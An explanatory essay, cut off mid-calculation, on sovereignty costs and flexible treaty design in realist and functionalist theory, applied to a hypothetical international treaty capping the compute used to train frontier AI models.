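# Sovereignty costs and international agreements that grow or change: flexible regimes, hierarchical control and treaties on frontier AI

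## What a state gives up when it binds itself

Sovereignty costs are the freedom of decision that a state loses when it accepts an international commitment. Scholars of international law and politics use the term to explain why governments refuse treaties, or weaken them before signing, even where cooperation would leave every party better off. The problem has long existed in trade, arms control and human rights. It now also arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because rules for such a fast-changing technology will probably have to change too.

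Suppose a government is considering a treaty that caps the computing power a company may use to train a single AI model. Any state may join, and a council of the member states may later lower the cap by a two-thirds vote. The government might think today's cap is too low. It might accept today's cap but fear the one the council will choose in five years. Or it might trust the present council but worry about who will sit on it by then. A negotiator trying to get the government to sign would need a different remedy for each worry.

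### The components of the cost

The usual definition comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whose 2000 article on hard and soft law described sovereignty costs as a range. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway starts from their range in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2007). At the mild end, a state gets an outcome it did not want on a single issue, as when a training run that its ministers would have allowed does not happen. Further along, the state loses authority over a whole subject, so that the council rather than the ministry decides how large a model may be. At the far end, the commitment encroaches on the state itself, for instance on its control of its territory or its relations with its own citizens.

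Hathaway thinks this definition is too broad. Read literally, it counts any event that changes an outcome as a sovereignty cost. Hathaway prefers a narrower sense, a reduction in the state's autonomy, under which a treaty that gives no power to an international body has little or no sovereignty cost. The narrower sense suits a lawyer asking whether authority has moved abroad, but it is less useful for explaining why states refuse agreements. A government may well reject a cap simply because it is low, even if no international body could ever change it. The broad sense works better for that purpose, as long as its steps are kept separate.

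How much sovereignty a state gives up under a treaty depends partly on the treaty's legal form. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes that form by three properties, each a matter of degree. Obligation means a rule legally binds a state, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means the rule is unambiguous about what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. The three can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on European security, is moderately precise and expressly non-binding. The World Trade Organization's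 agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all three.

Raising the level of obligation, precision or delegation normally raises the sovereignty cost. On the rationalist view that Shaffer and Pollack (2010) describe in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, states use binding language to signal that they are serious, so a state that then defaults damages its reputation more. Precision makes it harder for a state to interpret a rule in its own favour. A ministry can define "responsible development" to suit itself, but it cannot do that with a number. Delegation lets someone else decide what an unclear rule means. The founding competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly vague, and Abbott and colleagues point out that the European courts, Commission and Council built a rich body of law out of them.

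Precision has the opposite effect, however, when it applies to the powers of the international body. Bradley and Kelley (2008) observe in *The Concept of International Delegation* that a precise mandate leaves the body less room to act on its own, and that the UN Security Council has wide authority partly because its trigger for action, a "threat to the peace", is imprecise. A government wary of the council in the example might therefore want vague duties for itself and exact limits on what the council may decide.

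How much power a treaty delegates also depends on who counts as a recipient. Abbott and colleagues rate the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that destroy the ozone layer, as low on delegation because it gave no third party much authority to implement it. Yet a two-thirds vote of its members can tighten controls for all of them, including those that voted against. Bradley and Kelley also count power given to a collective body of states as delegation, which is more realistic for a state that loses the vote. That state has lost control to other governments instead of to officials or judges, which is no great improvement if one of those governments is a rival.

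A treaty's legal form does not show how much the treaty demands. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes the two, because an agreement of any form may require deep changes of policy or merely ratify what states were already doing. Political scientists use "depth" to mean how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Depth differs between members bound by the same text. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which in theory accept the same restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons, so it gives up nothing it would have used. A cap on large training runs would likewise take nothing from states that could not and would not carry them out, and would demand the most from the states whose signatures matter most.

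Bradley and Kelley add burdens that debates about sovereignty tend to overlook. States pay for the staff and operations of the international body to which they delegate, and they must accept a compromise between their preferred policy and those of other states. Bradley and Kelley expect delegation to be most burdensome in security, because security concerns the survival of the state.

### Consent as an answer

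Hathaway wrote against a group of American legal scholars, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, who held that international law was taking power from domestic lawmakers and giving it to distant institutions. Hathaway replied that a treaty binds a state only because the state agreed to it, and that in most cases the state may later take back the authority it gave. A member of the World Trade Organization can leave, so in Hathaway's view it lost no meaningful sovereignty by joining. On this account, delegation is one more way for a state to use its authority. It can even let a state achieve more, since a government that restricts itself may get others to accept the same restriction, which it could not have done by staying independent.

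Hathaway acknowledges limits to the argument. The people who consent may not be those who normally make the law. In the United States, the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote and the House of Representatives has no part. Governments also change. Hathaway counts 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among 187 states, and in each case the old regime's treaties continued to bind the new one. Unequal power can also limit a state's choices. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that Mexico entered the North American Free Trade Agreement because staying outside a deal between Canada and the United States would have been worse. Hathaway doubts the history and denies that such pressure amounts to coercion, since Mexico had no right to stop its neighbours from making a deal. Even so, a state in that position consents without having its preferred option, no agreement at all.

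Perhaps the most important limit, in Hathaway's view, is that a body may use its authority in ways its creators never expected. The European Court of Justice ruled that Community law prevails over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts. Neither doctrine was in the founding treaty, and on one prominent reading of the history, many member governments opposed the change. Hathaway answers that states which set up a court must expect it to develop the law, and often want it to, but concedes that this does not cover every case, because a body can go well beyond anything its creators had in mind.

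Hathaway persuasively answers the charge that delegation as such violates sovereignty, but the argument is less help to a government deciding whether to sign. A state can freely accept an agreement with high sovereignty costs, and Hathaway accepts that the size of those costs can only be settled case by case. The argument also depends heavily on the right to leave. Bradley and Kelley note that exit may be legally open but very hard in practice where membership is tied up with other arrangements, and they give the euro as an example. Where leaving would be ruinous, a state's original consent gives it little protection against what the other members decide next.

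### Three reasons to hesitate

The worries about the imagined AI treaty involve different losses of control. A demanding commitment takes away choices about conduct, and the government can identify those choices when it signs. It knows the cap and can ask its companies what it will cost them. The loss may be large, but it is fairly easy to estimate, and other parties can offer something in return.

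A state that accepts a commitment open to revision gives up control over what it will owe later. It is agreeing to a procedure, and the obligations that result will depend on future votes and on what the technology can do by then. Functionalist writers on the design of agreements see this uncertainty as the main reason for caution. How much control the state loses depends on the rule for making changes. If a new cap binds only the states that accept it, each member keeps a veto over its own obligations. If a majority can bind the rest, a member that dislikes the result must comply, break the treaty or leave.

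A state that joins a treaty open to new members gives up control over who else belongs. Accession, the entry of a state after the founders have made the treaty, may give a rival access to the benefits of membership. This troubles governments that care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with that rival. Accession also dilutes votes. Suppose a treaty has nine founders, four of them close allies, and every member votes under a two-thirds rule. Lowering a cap takes six votes, so the four allies can block it. Once there are twelve members, it takes eight votes, and the other eight members can outvote the allies even though the text of the treaty has not changed.

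That last loss arises only because the treaty can both be revised and admit new members. If changes bound only the states that accepted them, a hundred new members could impose nothing on the four allies. A state may therefore accept an open treaty or a revisable one but refuse a treaty that is both.

### What the law supplies when a treaty is silent

States can write almost any rule on these matters into a treaty. If they write none, the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply to the states that are party to it (FCDO 1980).

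The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protects states that do not want a treaty changed. Under Article 40, the parties must notify every contracting state of a proposed amendment, and each has a right to join in negotiating it. An amendment does not bind a party that stays out of the amending agreement. A state that joins the treaty after the amendment takes effect is bound by the amended version unless it declares otherwise, and by the original version in its dealings with parties that did not accept the amendment. Two sets of obligations can therefore apply at the same time, which is awkward for a cap that works only if everyone observes the same one.

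The convention is stricter about exit. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that withdraws on either basis must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the article to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. Parties to an AI treaty would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen rapid progress,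 so a government that wants to be able to leave on that ground should negotiate a clause that allows it.

### Instruments of flexibility and who controls them

Negotiators have a fairly standard set of devices for departing from these defaults.

| Instrument | What it does | Who has the decisive say |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Makes the parties meet at set times to examine how the treaty works | The parties together; a review alone changes no obligation |
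| Amendment | Changes the text of the treaty | Usually each state for itself |
| Tacit acceptance | Puts a change into effect for every state that does not object in time | Each state, if it acts before the deadline |
| Binding majority vote | Changes obligations for all members, including opponents | The majority |
| Reservation | Lets a state join while excluding or altering a provision | The joining state, where the treaty permits it |
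| Escape clause | Lets a state suspend an obligation for a time without leaving | The state, or a body that must approve the suspension |
| Withdrawal clause | Fixes when and with what notice a state may leave | The departing state |
| Fixed term | Ends an obligation on a set date unless states renew it | Each state at renewal |
| Accession clause | Sets out who may join later and on what terms | The founders in the text, or the members at the time |
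| Relaxation condition | In a treaty limiting AI, names what must happen before a limit rises | Whoever judges that the condition has been met |

The right-hand column concerns what economists who study contracts call residual control, the right to decide whatever an agreement left unsettled. No treaty settles everything, so somebody always holds this right, and arrangements form a scale according to who holds it. At one end, each state keeps it, because amendments bind only the states that accept them and any state may leave at once. Tacit acceptance is a small step away, because a state that misses the deadline to object loses its say. Binding votes go further, since other members can decide for a state against its will, though it may still leave.

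Flexible regimes occupy most of this range. A regime is a set of shared rules and decision procedures that states follow in one area without a superior authority over them. It is flexible when agreed procedures allow members to adjust, suspend or leave their obligations, or to admit new members. Hierarchical control is at the opposite end, where one authority, either a leading state or an international body, may give binding orders to the rest. The political scientist David Lake developed a theory of hierarchy to explain why states would accept a subordinate position. The UN Security Council comes close to hierarchical control on peace and security because it can bind states over their objection. Most lawyers also regard the UN Charter, which has no exit clause, as irrevocable.

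The same institution can fall at different points on the scale for different members. Bradley and Kelley note that the United States has strong control over the World Bank while other members have weak control, because they differ in votes, money and political weight. A small state may therefore see much more hierarchy in an institution that the United States regards as a flexible regime.

The AI treaty in the example falls somewhere in the middle. Each member votes on the cap, and if the treaty has a withdrawal clause, a member can also end its obligations by withdrawing after a notice period. Without that clause, Article 56 would in most cases bind a dissenting member to whatever cap the others chose.

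## The realist view: why states guard their freedom of action

Realist theories explain states' behavior by the absence of any authority above them. Realists call this absence anarchy, which in their usage does not imply disorder. Under anarchy a state must look after its own security, so realists conclude that it has good reason to keep residual control, however well an agreement has worked so far.

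Kenneth Waltz gave the realist argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which held that states with no authority above them worry about becoming dependent on one another. Within a country, a town can give up farming and buy its food elsewhere because courts and police enforce the sale. Nothing comparable enforces a sale between countries. States therefore try to control whatever they depend on, or to depend on it less, even where specialising would make them richer. The same reasoning applies to giving up control over decisions. A government that lets an international council set its limits on computing power depends on the council's goodwill, and has nowhere to appeal if it loses that goodwill. In 2000, Waltz still held that nuclear weapons had changed how states provide for their security but had left them in a world of self-help.

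In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) sets out the five assumptions behind this view: the international system is anarchic, and states have some capacity to attack, can never be certain of one another's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, but together they give every state reason to fear the others. Uncertainty about intentions matters most for a long-lived agreement, because a government may judge correctly that its partners are friendly today but cannot know who will govern them in ten years.

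### The partner's share

Waltz also argued that an insecure state offered a deal that benefits both sides will ask who gains more, because the partner might use a larger share to damage or destroy it. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this remark into a critique of liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who held that institutions help self-interested states cooperate, chiefly by reducing the fear of cheating. Their standard illustration was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) works through a version in which, over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both cheat but only 3 if both cooperate, so cooperation is clearly better in the long run. But liberals cannot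 use so simple a game to dismiss the realist worry, because its payoffs include only what each player gets, not how a player feels about falling behind.

Grieco's remedy was to put the partner's gain into the state's own calculation:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose a deal brings the state 10 and its partner 14. At k = 1, the state subtracts the gap of 4 from its own gain and values the deal at 6. At k = 2.5, it subtracts 10 and values the deal at zero. Above that it refuses, although signing would leave it 10 better off in absolute terms. A state whose partner gains more will refuse once k exceeds V/(W − V), so for a given gap, the less the state gains, the lower the k at which it refuses.

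Grieco likens k to a coefficient in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state believes it must match increases in a rival's weapons and is in effect an index of fear. Grieco expects k to be higher towards an adversary than towards an ally, but above zero even between allies. He describes states as "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will gain on them but need not want to come out ahead themselves. Mearsheimer goes further and expects states to seek as large an advantage as they can get. A defensive state might sign a treaty that preserves the existing balance, while a state of Mearsheimer's kind would keep looking for terms that improved its position.

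In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), the political scientist Robert Lieshout accepts the basic tenets of realism but considers Grieco's formula faulty. He points out that in Grieco's text a state declines any arrangement from which its partners gain more, whereas under the formula it often accepts. If a state expects 25 and its partner 60, and k is 0.7, the state values the deal at 0.5 and signs. Lieshout counts this as a failure to express the theory, but it could equally be a reason to prefer the formula, since states do sign unequal agreements and a theory that ruled them all out would be easy to refute.

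Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco leaves out what happens if the state refuses, is more damaging. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself, because the alternative is worse than any gap in gains. Conversely, a state may decline a deal that favours it if it prefers the present situation. A state therefore has to compare joining with not joining, and Grieco's formula covers only joining.

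States can also address unequal gains by dividing them differently. At k = 3, the state in the first example values its payoff of 10 against its partner's 14 at minus 2, so it refuses. If the partner transfers just 0.3 of a unit, the deal becomes barely acceptable, because each unit transferred narrows the gap by two. Grieco knew that governments do this. European governments gave Italy and Ireland special subsidies to attract them into the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the capital for a Nordic development bank that would have supported Norwegian industry. Relative gains are therefore a weaker obstacle to a fixed bargain than they first appear, provided that the parties can measure the gap and have something to transfer. Both conditions are harder to meet when an agreement will change, because nobody can yet measure a gap that a later revision will open.

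### Institutions as reflections of power

Realists also doubt that rules can make a powerful state keep its commitments. Mearsheimer argues that the most powerful states create and shape institutions to maintain or increase their share of world power. In his account, institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have only marginal influence. His example is NATO, the Western military alliance. He holds that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but that the balance between two superpowers kept Europe stable, and NATO was essentially the American tool for managing one side of that balance. On this view, a treaty's terms will change when the distribution of power changes, whether or not the text provides for it, and a review clause will cause little change by itself.

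The political scientist John Ruggie replied to Mearsheimer by pointing to how those institutions began. Ruggie agrees that the United States pursued its interests after 1945 and tried to manage the balance of power. But its policymakers also had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists consistently opposed those aims. This history counts against the idea that great powers build only what realists would advise, but it does not show that the institutions later constrained the United States, which Mearsheimer denies.

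Mearsheimer's position is also hard to reconcile with the realist explanation of why states are reluctant to join institutions. If institutions had no force of their own, a great power could ignore a hostile vote, so it would lose little by joining a body that might vote against it. A realist could answer that open defiance would damage the state's interests, or that rivals could use the vote to organise pressure, but a realist who gives either answer accepts that the rules have some effect. Grieco's argument avoids this problem because it assumes only that agreements produce unequal gains. Mearsheimer's is more useful for predicting what great powers will demand as a condition of joining, such as a veto or votes weighted in their favour.

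### Revision after power has shifted

Suppose two rivals each gain 10 from a treaty. A later revision will move 2 units from one to the other, and neither knows which will benefit. Each state will end up with either 12 to its rival's 8 or 8 to its rival's 12, so its average gain is still 10. Under Grieco's formula, with k = 2.5, the good outcome is worth 22 and the bad one minus 2. The average is again 10, so the prospect of revision doesn't lower the treaty's expected value to either state.

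That result depends on the formula's bonus for being ahead. A purely defensive state would get no such bonus, so it would value the good outcome at 12 and the bad one still at minus 2, for an average of 5. The chance of revision halves the treaty's value to that state, even though the expected gains are unchanged. If the state also believes its rival is rising, and puts the chance of the bad outcome at nine in ten, the average falls below zero and it refuses to sign. Realist reluctance to accept revision therefore depends on fear of falling behind, or on a belief about who is likely to control the next decision. To control it, the rival may need only enough influence over other members to assemble a majority.

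A declining leader faces a further problem, even if it cares only about its own gains. Powell (2004) describes a body of work on bargains that fail because the parties cannot commit to following through. Even bargainers who know everything about one another's strength and aims may end up fighting over something they could have divided.

For example, two rivals might be able to share a benefit worth 10 in each of two periods. The leader could instead use its present advantage to shut the challenger out. That struggle would waste much of the benefit but leave the leader with 6 in each period, or 12 in all. To win the leader's cooperation, the challenger can offer at most the whole 10 in the first period. By the second period the challenger will be stronger and will dictate the division. If the leader can still expect 3 then, cooperation brings it 13 in all and it accepts. If power is shifting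 so fast that it can expect only 1, cooperation brings it 11 and it chooses the struggle, even though the two could have shared 20. A promise to leave the leader 3 in the second period would save the agreement if the leader could rely on it, but the challenger will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and nobody can make it do so.

For realists this is the main danger in an agreement that evolves. A revision clause gives whichever state becomes stronger a lawful way to get the terms its strength allows. Removing the clause helps the leader only if the challenger would lose something by breaking or leaving the treaty. Otherwise the challenger, once stronger, can still demand new terms by threatening to leave. An agreement that slowed the shift in power, as an arms limit might, would protect the leader better, but the challenger would then have more reason than the leader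 to refuse it. The argument applies only to rapid shifts. In the example, the leader signs readily when it expects to lose some of its position but not most of it.

### New members and states with no good choice

Vote counts alone give founders a reason to be wary of new members, since a blocking minority among nine members may not be one among twelve. Realists add that the new members' alignments matter more than their number. Three that depend on a founder for their defence may increase its influence, while one ally of its rival could change the outcome of a vote. A realist would therefore expect founders to admit states selectively, or to keep important decisions in a smaller body whose membership does not grow.

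Formal work partly supports this. In a model by Stone and co-authors, the distribution of power determines how broad and deep an agreement is. A large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute intensively, and builds institutions for it, while a smaller leading state gathers a broader coalition whose members make shallow commitments. The model links open membership to a less dominant leader, but it does not show whether fear of losing control is the cause.

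Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how some regimes grow even though the new members dislike them, using Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary cooperation as cases. The argument depends on the choice that Lieshout found missing from Grieco's formula. Suppose a government values a world without the regime at 0, membership at minus 2, and exclusion from a regime that others have formed at minus 5. If it had a veto, it would block the regime. But if the others can go ahead without it, a world without the regime is no longer an option, and joining is better than being excluded. Gruber called this ability to go ahead "go-it-alone power". The others don't need to threaten the reluctant state, because they can form the regime in their own interest and let it join.

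Hathaway disputed this history in Mexico's case, but the logic does not depend on one example. A long list of members is therefore poor evidence that a regime has overcome the fear of sovereignty costs, because some members may have joined to avoid something worse. But going ahead without a state puts pressure on it only if the group does well by itself and the outsider suffers. A trade bloc can meet both conditions. A cap on military or technological development often meets neither, since a rival outside the cap can overtake the states that observe it. Founders of such a treaty would have to attach some benefit that outsiders cannot get, such as access to a market or scarce equipment.

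### When states can ignore the gap

The most influential reply to Grieco denied that states differ in how much they inherently care about a rival's gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to explaining the dispute between realists and institutionalists by different assumptions about what states want. He used a simple game to reformulate it in terms of the situations states face. A state interested only in its own welfare will still worry about a partner's larger share if the partner can convert it into military strength and attack at low cost. The same state can tolerate the gap if war is too costly to be a usable option. In Grieco's terms, k depends on the technology of war and could fall close to zero.

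Mearsheimer objects that such conditions are rare. Powell's argument requires weapons that favour defence, and experts do not agree on how to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because two states able to destroy each other have little to gain from attack. Yet the Cold War superpowers had thousands of them and still competed intensely over relative position. This is a strong point, and Mearsheimer adds that Powell offers no historical counterexample.

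The evidence from trade is difficult for both camps. Mearsheimer cites Stephen Krasner's research on international communications, Grieco's on the removal of non-tariff barriers, and Michael Mastanduno's on American policy towards Japan over a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. In each case, governments worried more about how the gains would be divided than about cheating. Keohane later acknowledged that he had paid too little attention to distribution. But these governments were allies with almost no reason to fear attack from one another, and Mearsheimer agrees with Powell that fear for survival cannot explain such conduct between the United States and the European Community. The motive was more likely commercial, since a government may believe that national prosperity depends on its own firms beating foreign ones. Grieco counts that motive as realist, but Mearsheimer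 does not. The trade studies therefore support Grieco's claim that governments care about differences in gains, but not the explanation that they do so because anarchy threatens their survival.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but finds that the effect weakens as more states are involved. In a world of only two states, the deal worth 10 to one state and 14 to its partner would leave the first state 4 behind its sole competitor. In a world of ten equal states, the first state would still fall 4 behind its partner, but it would move 10 ahead of each of the other eight. If it refused, its partner could make the same deal with another state, and the first state would then fall behind both. Having more states also helps with security, because a state that does fall behind can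 look for allies.

This complicates the realist case against accession. New members dilute the founders' votes, but those that are independent powers would also make the rivalry between any two members matter less. They will not have that effect if each lines up behind one of two leaders.

Realists answered that the world seldom meets Snidal's conditions, since historical systems with several great powers have usually had five or six, often of very unequal strength. Grieco also objected that Snidal's model assumes cooperating states share the gains equally, which removes the gap it was meant to study. Snidal concedes that relative gains have important consequences between two actors, and may alter results when there are few states or some are much stronger than the rest. Waltz's work suggests why the two-state case is different. With several great powers, a state can rely partly on allies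 to balance a threat, but with only two, neither can find an ally large enough to make up for falling behind the other.

The realist argument is therefore strongest where two states lead a field with military uses and the rest are far behind. In such a field, the number of parties to a treaty may be misleading. If a hundred states signed a cap on AI training but only the United States and China could exceed it, only those two would count for Snidal's argument.

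### What would count against realism

The coefficient k makes the theory easy to protect from evidence. If a state refuses an agreement, an observer can conclude that k was high, and if it signs, that k was low. The formula predicts something only if the observer estimates k beforehand, from evidence such as the history of hostility between the parties and the military value of what they are exchanging. Legro and Moravcsik (1999) made a broader version of this criticism. They accept that theories advance by being refined to explain anomalies, but argue that realists had borrowed ideas from competing theories until realism was no longer distinct from them. NATO illustrates the problem. Mearsheimer reports the realist view that, with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance must either disappear or reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power. NATO survived and admitted many new members,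 which refutes the prediction only if enlargement does not count as reconstitution.

Grieco proposed a fairer standard, the crucial experiment, in which a theory succeeds where it was least expected to and its rival fails where it was most expected to succeed. The hard case for realism is economic relations among rich democracies, which is why Grieco studied trade, while the hard case for institutionalism is military relations between hostile blocs. Mearsheimer points out that arms control agreements between the superpowers, which might look like an institutionalist success in such a case, roughly reflected the existing distribution of power and dealt with the fear of cheating. Realism can accommodate a treaty that freezes parity between rivals, whatever its legal form.

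A binding treaty open to revision would test the realist view more severely. Suppose one of two leading rivals accepted limits on a technology with clear military value, under a rule that let a majority tighten them without its consent. If it then lost a vote that hurt it more than its rival, and complied even though it could have tolerated the consequences of leaving, realists could not easily explain its compliance by power or by a favourable division of the gains. The Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten controls by a two-thirds vote, comes close in form, but the chemicals it controls are not decisive in war. Five great powers kept a veto on the UN Security Council, where the stakes are military, as a realist would expect.

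A government's refusal to sign a revisable treaty is weaker evidence that it fears its rival's gains than it seems, because the government may instead be unsure how much future obligations will burden it at home. A state that fears its rival's gains should hold back even when its own burden is certain and modest, as long as the rival stands to gain more. It should also become more willing to sign if that gap closes, even if its own burden is no clearer. If reluctant governments instead signed once they had a trial period or better information, with the gap unchanged, the realist explanation for their reluctance would be wrong.

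## The functionalist view: reluctance as a response to uncertainty

Functionalist theories explain institutions by the problems they solve for their members. They attribute states' reluctance to commit to agreements mainly to uncertainty about future obligations. Functionalists accept the realist view that states are self-interested and operate under anarchy, but they are more hopeful about cooperation because they think negotiators can design agreements to deal with this uncertainty.

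### Why states want regimes

In the 1970s many scholars held that strong regimes needed one dominant state to create and uphold them. This theory of hegemonic stability could not easily explain why the trade and monetary arrangements that the United States had sponsored after 1945 outlasted its economic dominance. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, replied that the theory dealt only with the supply of regimes and left out demand, or why states would want regimes and help to maintain them.

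Keohane (1984) drew his answer in *After Hegemony* from the economics of market failure. He gives the example of a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. The economist Ronald Coase had shown that parties can reach such bargains without a government ordering them to, provided that legal rights are clear, everyone has full information and negotiation costs nothing. Governments dealing with one another never have these conditions, so they can miss bargains that would benefit all of them. Regimes partly make up for the lack of these conditions.

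Regimes cut bargaining costs because states agree on rules and procedures once instead of starting over with every dispute. The saving grows with what Keohane calls issue density, the number and importance of connected issues in one field. For example, a country may be able to lower its industrial tariffs only if others lower their agricultural ones. A regime that covers both brings the right negotiators together and lets them trade concessions. Occasional agreements are enough when issues are few and separate.

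Information matters even more in this account. A government that cannot judge a partner's intentions will discount its promises, just as a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will hesitate to buy either. Regimes help by setting standards for judging states' conduct and by bringing officials into regular contact. Keohane infers that secretive governments are at a disadvantage because they cannot convince partners that their commitment is genuine. Open governments have a different problem, since partners can see their domestic disagreements and may doubt that their leaders can keep their promises.

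Regimes do not require a dominant state, although one may make them easier to found. They are also easier to maintain than to create, because an existing regime provides information and contacts that its founders lacked. This helps to explain why American-sponsored regimes lasted. It also gives cautious states a reason to hesitate before signing, since an agreement may be hard to end even when nobody would create it now.

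### Control, insurance and the cost of keeping options open

Regimes do not remove all uncertainty. A state that relies on one takes on a new risk that other members will break their commitments or make decisions that hurt it. Keohane accepts that short-term stability may not be worth having if a state gains it by depending more on the future decisions of others. A government must therefore weigh sovereignty costs against the risks of having no regime.

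The result depends partly on the kind of regime. In a control-oriented regime, such as the postwar trade regime, members accept rules on their own conduct so that each can predict and limit what the others do. An insurance regime mostly leaves conduct alone and spreads the losses when something goes wrong. STABEX, a 1975 European Community scheme, helped African, Caribbean and Pacific countries when their earnings from exports such as cocoa or coffee fell below a certain level. The International Energy Agency, a body of oil-importing states, has rules for sharing oil in an emergency.

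Keohane expected governments to turn to insurance when no coalition was strong enough to control events. Insurance usually restricts a state less than control does, though an obligation to hand over oil in a crisis is still significant. But pooling risk does not help when all members suffer losses at once. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested an exception, in which rivals might want a scheme that stopped a common disaster from changing their relative positions. Keohane doubted that the states that came out ahead would pay. Parties to an AI treaty could perhaps insure one another against a cyberattack on a single country, but not against a failure that harmed them all. To prevent such a failure they would need control, which requires giving up more sovereignty.

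In the last chapter of *After Hegemony*, Keohane argues that governments also lose something when they keep their options open, as realists often advise. If a government insists on being able to change course at any time, others cannot plan around its promises, so they offer it less or deal with someone else. If a state reserves the right to exceed a cap on computing power whenever it likes, its rivals have little reason to hold back, and it loses the restraint it wanted from them.

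This is a good answer to governments that count only what they give up by signing. It has less force for a state so important that others must deal with it even if it is unreliable. Even so, the United States spent some years following international monetary rules that restricted its freedom, before breaking them in August 1971. Keohane explains such compliance by arguing that breaking one rule can endanger agreements on other matters, and that a broken regime is hard to replace.

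### Matching the design to the problem

This theory explains why states want regimes better than it explains why regimes differ so much. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, took up that question in 2001 as the opening of a joint project. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to advance their own goals, and they compare the results along five dimensions:

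- membership, or who belongs
- scope, or which issues the institution covers
- centralization, or how far a single body gathers information, organises bargaining or enforces rules
- control, or how members take collective decisions, above all by voting
- flexibility, or how the arrangement copes with new circumstances

Flexibility can be adaptive or transformative. An escape clause is adaptive because it deals with an exceptional case and leaves the rules unchanged. An expiry date or a duty to renegotiate is transformative because it reopens the rules.

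Sixteen conjectures connect these dimensions to the problems states face. The project distinguishes uncertainty about how other states will behave, what they want, and what an agreement will lead to. The last, which Koremenos and colleagues call uncertainty about the state of the world, matters most to a government worried about its future obligations. The table covers the nine conjectures on membership, control and flexibility. Its final column gives the results from the project's eight studies, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reported them in *Rational Design*.

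| As this increases | Negotiators should choose | Because | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what others want | Stricter membership | Only a committed state will pay a high price of entry | 2 for |
| Incentives to cheat | Stricter membership | Members can deny outsiders the benefits | 3 against, 2 of them weakly |
| Conflict over dividing the gains | Wider membership | More members make more trade-offs possible | 3 for, 1 of them weakly |
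| Number of states | Less control for each state | Many vetoes would paralyse decisions | 1 against |
| Inequality of contributions | More control for large contributors | The institution cannot work without them | 1 weakly for |
| Uncertainty about consequences | More control for each state | A veto protects against the unforeseen | 2 for |
| Uncertainty about consequences | More flexibility | States can adjust after a shock | 5 for |
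| Conflict over dividing the gains | More flexibility | Each bargain binds for less time, so less depends on it | 3 for, 1 against |
| Number of states | Less flexibility | Renegotiation becomes slower and dearer | 1 for |

The conjecture linking uncertainty to flexibility scored best, which supports the functionalist account of why governments want a way to reconsider. But the evidence is weaker than the scores make it look, because contributors examined only the conjectures that suited their subjects, and two of the eight studies consisted mainly of formal models.

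The failed conjecture on control is more revealing. It implied that each state would give up some of its say as the postwar aviation regime gained members, but states did not. Koremenos and colleagues attribute this to the very high sovereignty costs of air transport, which mattered to governments as a symbol and for their security. The conjecture thus failed where states had most reason to guard their authority, and sovereignty costs are not among the theory's variables.

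The conjectures can also conflict. If a treaty covers a poorly understood technology, the uncertainty is a reason for vetoes and easy revision, but having a hundred members is a reason against both. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that large groups may rely less on renegotiation and more on a central body, which could police the use of escape clauses or adjust the terms itself. That would make bargaining easier, but a cautious government would again have to worry about what the central body might decide.

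### Fixed terms and the value of learning

Koremenos had developed her own model, which makes the case for flexibility more precise. In it, states know that an agreement will produce gains but not how those gains will be divided. They learn the division from experience with the agreement, so they may prefer to sign for a limited period and renegotiate with better information.

A simple calculation shows why a trial period can change a government's decision. The first period of a treaty is worth +4 to a state. Afterwards the treaty will prove worth either +6 or −16, with equal chance. If the treaty is permanent, the state expects

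4 + ½(6) + ½(−16) = −1

and refuses. Now let the treaty expire after the first period unless the state renews it, and let the renewal decision cost 1 in time and negotiation. By then the state knows which outcome it faces. It renews if the treaty is worth +6 and leaves if it is worth −16, so it expects

4 − 1 + ½(6) + ½(0) = 6

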